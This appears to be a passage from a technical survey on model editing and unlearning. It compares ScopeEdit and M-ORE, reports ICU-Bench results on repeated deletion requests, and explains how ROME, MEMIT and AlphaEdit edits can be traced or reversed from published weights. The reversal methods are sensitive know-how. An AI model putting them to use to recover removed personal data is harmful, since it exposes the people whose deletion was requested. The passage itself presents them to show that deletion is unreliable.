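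*Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, examined M-ORE edits that worked on the original input. Of these, 62.2% also worked on equivalent inputs without affecting unrelated ones, 28.6% failed on new wordings or images, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, and 2.0% had both problems.

The proposed remedy, ScopeEdit, splits each update into two parts. One always applies in full. The other is meant to carry the correction over to new images and wordings, and a gate γ between 0 and 1 controls its strength:

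γ = σ(β(cos − τ)) · (shorter length / longer length)

The cosine and the lengths are computed from two keys, one from the question and one from the image. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β and τ are constants. The gate opens only when the two keys point in similar directions and have similar lengths.

After 100 caption edits to LLaVA, ScopeEdit scored 86.4% on image generality, compared with 78.3% for M-ORE. Its gain on E-VQA is doubtful. ScopeEdit averaged 92.6 and M-ORE 90.1 in the same tests, but the original M-ORE paper reports 93.1. On VLKEB, which uses more natural images, both methods had an image locality of only about 51% after 100 edits. Locality was already below 58% after one edit, so most of this weakness comes from single edits affecting unrelated inputs. All these editing scores come from two older models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5.

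### A hundred deletion requests

Damage also accumulates over repeated deletions. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language models on 1,000 invented people, half described in medical reports and half in employment contracts. The models then received 100 deletion requests in a row, each covering seven people. After every ten requests, the researchers also tested the models on 180 people who should not have been forgotten. Some questions included the full document, some included it with the private details masked, and some were text only.

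The table shows accuracy on image questions after the first and the hundredth request. The "forget" column covers the people in the current requests, so its two figures are for different people. VQAv2 is a general test of answering questions about pictures.

| Model and method | Forget | Retain | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no unlearning | 91.2% → 89.1% | 88.9% → 88.1% | 76.8% |
| Gradient difference | 88.2% → 25.3% | 81.8% → 45.5% | 65.8% → 44.7% |
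| MANU | 88.2% → 21.8% | 71.5% → 25.2% | 67.9% → 10.3% |
| MMUnlearner | 76.5% → 33.3% | 75.5% → 42.7% | 76.3% → 68.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no unlearning | 64.7% → 65.8% | 66.2% → 67.2% | 69.3% |
| Gradient difference | 61.8% → 34.2% | 56.0% → 41.2% | 67.2% → 63.6% |
| MANU | 64.7% → 24.2% | 60.3% → 23.8% | 60.0% → 15.8% |
| MMUnlearner | 50.0% → 32.5% | 52.0% → 57.3% | 67.4% → 12.1% |

The table omits gradient ascent and NPO because both failed too early. NPO had no usable results by the tenth request on either model, and after 20 requests gradient ascent had reduced LLaVA's accuracy on both groups to below 1%.

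Much of the apparent improvement from the first deletions to the later ones is general damage to the model. Gradient difference hardly affected Qwen2-VL's performance on the first seven people it was meant to forget. By the hundredth request, the model failed on most of the people it was meant to forget and on more than half of those it was meant to remember. After 100 rounds of MANU, both models performed about equally badly on the two groups.

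Testing only on the retain set can miss damage to a model's other abilities. When MMUnlearner was applied to LLaVA, accuracy on the people the model was meant to remember rose slightly, but accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 53.4% after 50 unlearning requests and 12.1% after 100.

Wang and colleagues also report that forgotten facts return. Their rebound score measures how much accuracy on all previously forgotten people rises from one batch of ten requests to the next, counting falls as zero. For MMUnlearner, it averaged 1.95 points over the first 50 requests and 5.45 over all 100. But the group grows with every batch, so the score can rise without anyone's data coming back. If accuracy is 20% on the first 70 people and 40% on the next 70, the average rises from 20% to 30% even though accuracy on the first 70 hasn't changed. Retesting each earlier group separately would show whether its facts had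 returned.

Developers can avoid stacking deletions by collecting the requests that arrive within the legal deadline and processing them in a single run. ICU-Bench does not test whether this works better, and a larger forget set can make unlearning harder.

### Taking one edit out

If the maintainer has stored the update from a single rank-one edit, subtracting it restores the original matrix, apart from rounding error. With two edits, the result depends on which one is withdrawn, because the second was computed on weights that the first had already changed.

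In this example, W = I and the rank-one formula uses C = I. The first edit maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) by adding ΔW₁, with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the new weights have rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The second edit must map (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0). The new weights map it to (0, 1.4), so the edit adds ΔW₂, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.84, −1.12).

| Weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
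| Original | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| After the first edit | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |
| After both edits | (0.6, 0.16) | (1, 0) |
| After both edits, with the first subtracted | (1.6, −0.84) | (1.6, −0.6) |
| If only the second edit had ever been made | (1.24, −0.48) | (1, 0) |

In the third row, the second edit has pulled the first key's output away from its target of (0, 1), which is the wear described above. The fourth row shows the problem with withdrawing an edit. Subtracting ΔW₁ removes a contribution that the second edit relied on, so the second key's output is now (1.6, −0.6) instead of (1, 0). The error equals the change the first edit made to its own key's output, (−1, 1), multiplied by the keys' overlap of 0.6, with the sign reversed. It would be zero only if the keys did not overlap.

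Subtracting edits in reverse order avoids this error. To withdraw the first of two edits, the maintainer subtracts the second, then the first, and recomputes the second. With many edits, it is simpler to return to a saved copy of the weights and repeat every edit except the unwanted one. This is practical with a fast editor. In the ScopeEdit tests, M-ORE took about 0.9 seconds per edit on LLaVA, or a minute and a half for 100 edits. AlphaEdit took 88 seconds per edit, or about two and a half hours for 100.

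### Finding and reversing edits without the original weights

Someone with both the original and the edited weights can subtract one from the other. For a ROME edit, every row of the difference is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*, where k\* is the key of the edited subject. Multiplying by C, which anyone can estimate from Wikipedia text, gives the direction of k\*. That person could then run a list of names through the model to see which one produces that key. A deletion edit could therefore reveal that somebody had asked for Mara Lind's data to be removed.

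Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to use the edited weights alone to find the new answer each edit had introduced, working with text-only models. They made 600 edits and trained one layer of the model to output the new answer for each. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, while the edited matrix changed between examples. On unseen edits, GPT2-XL gave the right answer in 99.4% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 91.2%. The training edits all started from the same original model, so anyone repeating this needs a supply of such edits.

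Their method for reversing an edit requires no training. It writes the edited matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered by their singular values:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

One way to reverse an edit is to split the edited weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition and drop the largest few. This works because an edit must be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to end up in the largest components. Suppose the original matrix is the 2×2 identity and an edit adds 9 to the top-left entry. The singular values are then 10 and 1. Dropping the larger one removes the edit but also the original 1 in that entry, so the reversal is only approximate.

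In GPT2-XL, the largest component was almost identical to the ROME update (cosine similarity 0.98), and dropping 11 components restored the original next token for 94.5% of edits. In Llama-3-8B, the edit was spread over several components, and dropping 15 restored the original token for 80.0% of edits. The next table gives the ranges across the models tested with each editing method, using the number of dropped components that worked best.

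| Editing method | New answer inferred | Original next token recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91.2–99.4% | 62.9–94.5% |
| MEND | 99.5–99.7% | 71.0–74.4% |
| MEMIT | 66.2–91.2% | 54.9–74.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.9–2.8% | 64–81% |

AlphaEdit hides the new answer well, but the original answer can still be recovered. Reversing its edits required deleting far more components (2,162 in Llama-3-8B) because AlphaEdit keeps its updates out of the directions that stored facts use most. Adding more edits did little to prevent reversal. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in ten batches, the reversal method still recovered the original token for 81% of edits in GPT2-XL and 62% in Llama-3-8B.

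Recovering the next token does not always recover a fact. Many of the original continuations were phrases such as "the age of". A reversed model also sometimes gave a different answer from the original, such as Mexico instead of Georgia for the location of a road. Youssef and colleagues chose the number of components by checking against the original outputs. Someone without those outputs could instead try several numbers and collect the candidates.

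### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Dropping whole components removes useful corrections along with unwanted ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, proposed a finer method, also tested only on text models. It works on the 256 or 512 largest components of the edited matrix:

1. Attach a gate between 0 and 1 to every entry of the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ. A gate near 0 shrinks its entry.
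2. Build a rough reference model by dropping all these components. It stands in for the original model, which the method assumes is unavailable.
3. Train the gates so that the model agrees with the reference on the chosen facts. A penalty discourages changes at any position other than the last token of the subject's name.
4. Rescale the vectors to their old lengths and put the matrix back together.

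Because the training does not protect the remaining edits, the method relies on each edit occupying only a few entries, so that shrinking one leaves the others mostly intact.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them. As a simple alternative, they also used AlphaEdit to edit those 50 facts back to the reference model's answers. For reversed edits, the table gives the share of facts whose next token matched the original model's. For kept edits, it gives the share that matched the edited model's.

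| Dataset, model and original editor | Reversed: gates | Reversed: editing back | Kept: gates | Kept: editing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT2-XL, ROME | 96% | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B, ROME | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 59% | 59% | 55% | 77% |
| ZsRE, GPT2-XL, ROME | 97% | 99% | 77% | 47% |
| ZsRE, Llama-3-8B, ROME | 73% | 61% | 87% | 86% |

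The gates can separate edits to some degree, but they don't consistently work better than editing back. On CounterFact, editing back preserved more of the other edits in all three rows. Edits spread over several layers, as with MEMIT, were harder to separate. Reversing a single edit harmed the other edits less. For Llama-3-8B edited with SimIE, a version of ROME that takes earlier edits into account, the share of kept edits rose from 80% to 93%, although the success rate on reversed edits fell slightly, from 74% to 69%.

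The method requires the user to already know which facts were edited, so it suits someone who has downloaded a model and found a harmful edit in it. A maintainer who has the original weights can instead reapply the wanted edits to them.

### Why a reversible edit is not a deletion

If someone can reverse an edit using only the published weights, the edit has hidden the old fact rather than removed it. The experiments on text models show that edits made with ROME, MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit can often be reversed this way. Suppose a maintainer uses one of these methods to replace Mara Lind's address with "I don't know" and then publishes the weights. Tracing the edit would reveal only the refusal, but reversing it could restore the address, so the maintainer should assume that a stranger may recover it.

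The experiments replaced one answer with another, and none involved refusals or photos. They also did not test edits made by ordinary fine-tuning, M-ORE or ScopeEdit, or the unlearning methods described earlier. Those changes may be harder to reverse because they can be spread over many directions, but even a failed reversal would not prove that a fact had been deleted, since later fine-tuning can bring facts back without reversing the edit. If the original model is public, the address is still in that model, so nobody needs to reverse the edit to recover it.

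### Memories and records

Corrections stored in external memory are the easiest to withdraw. To undo one in SERAC, IKE or LiveEdit, the maintainer deletes its entry or adapter. No later correction depends on the deleted one. However, storage grows with every edit, and the time needed to find the right entry can grow too. M-ORE keeps both constant by mixing all its edits into the same matrices, so removing one requires a stored update or repeating the others.

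Siyuan Li and colleagues call for controlled access to editing and for a record of where each edit came from. For corrections, the maintainer should keep:

- the weights from before the first edit
- each request, with its photo, question, old answer, new answer and reason
- each update, with the layers it changed, the method's settings and any running statistics such as M-ORE's S
- the order of the edits
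- the test results before and after each edit, including repeat tests of earlier corrections and deletions

Some of these records preserve information that a deletion is meant to remove. The old weights still contain Mara Lind's address, and it can also be recovered from the new weights and the stored update together. Returning to the old weights to withdraw an unrelated correction would also restore the address to the live model. Once a deletion has passed its tests, the maintainer should save the resulting weights as the starting point for later edits and destroy the older weights and the deletion update. The log can still record when the deletion happened and which tests the model passed, without repeating the address.
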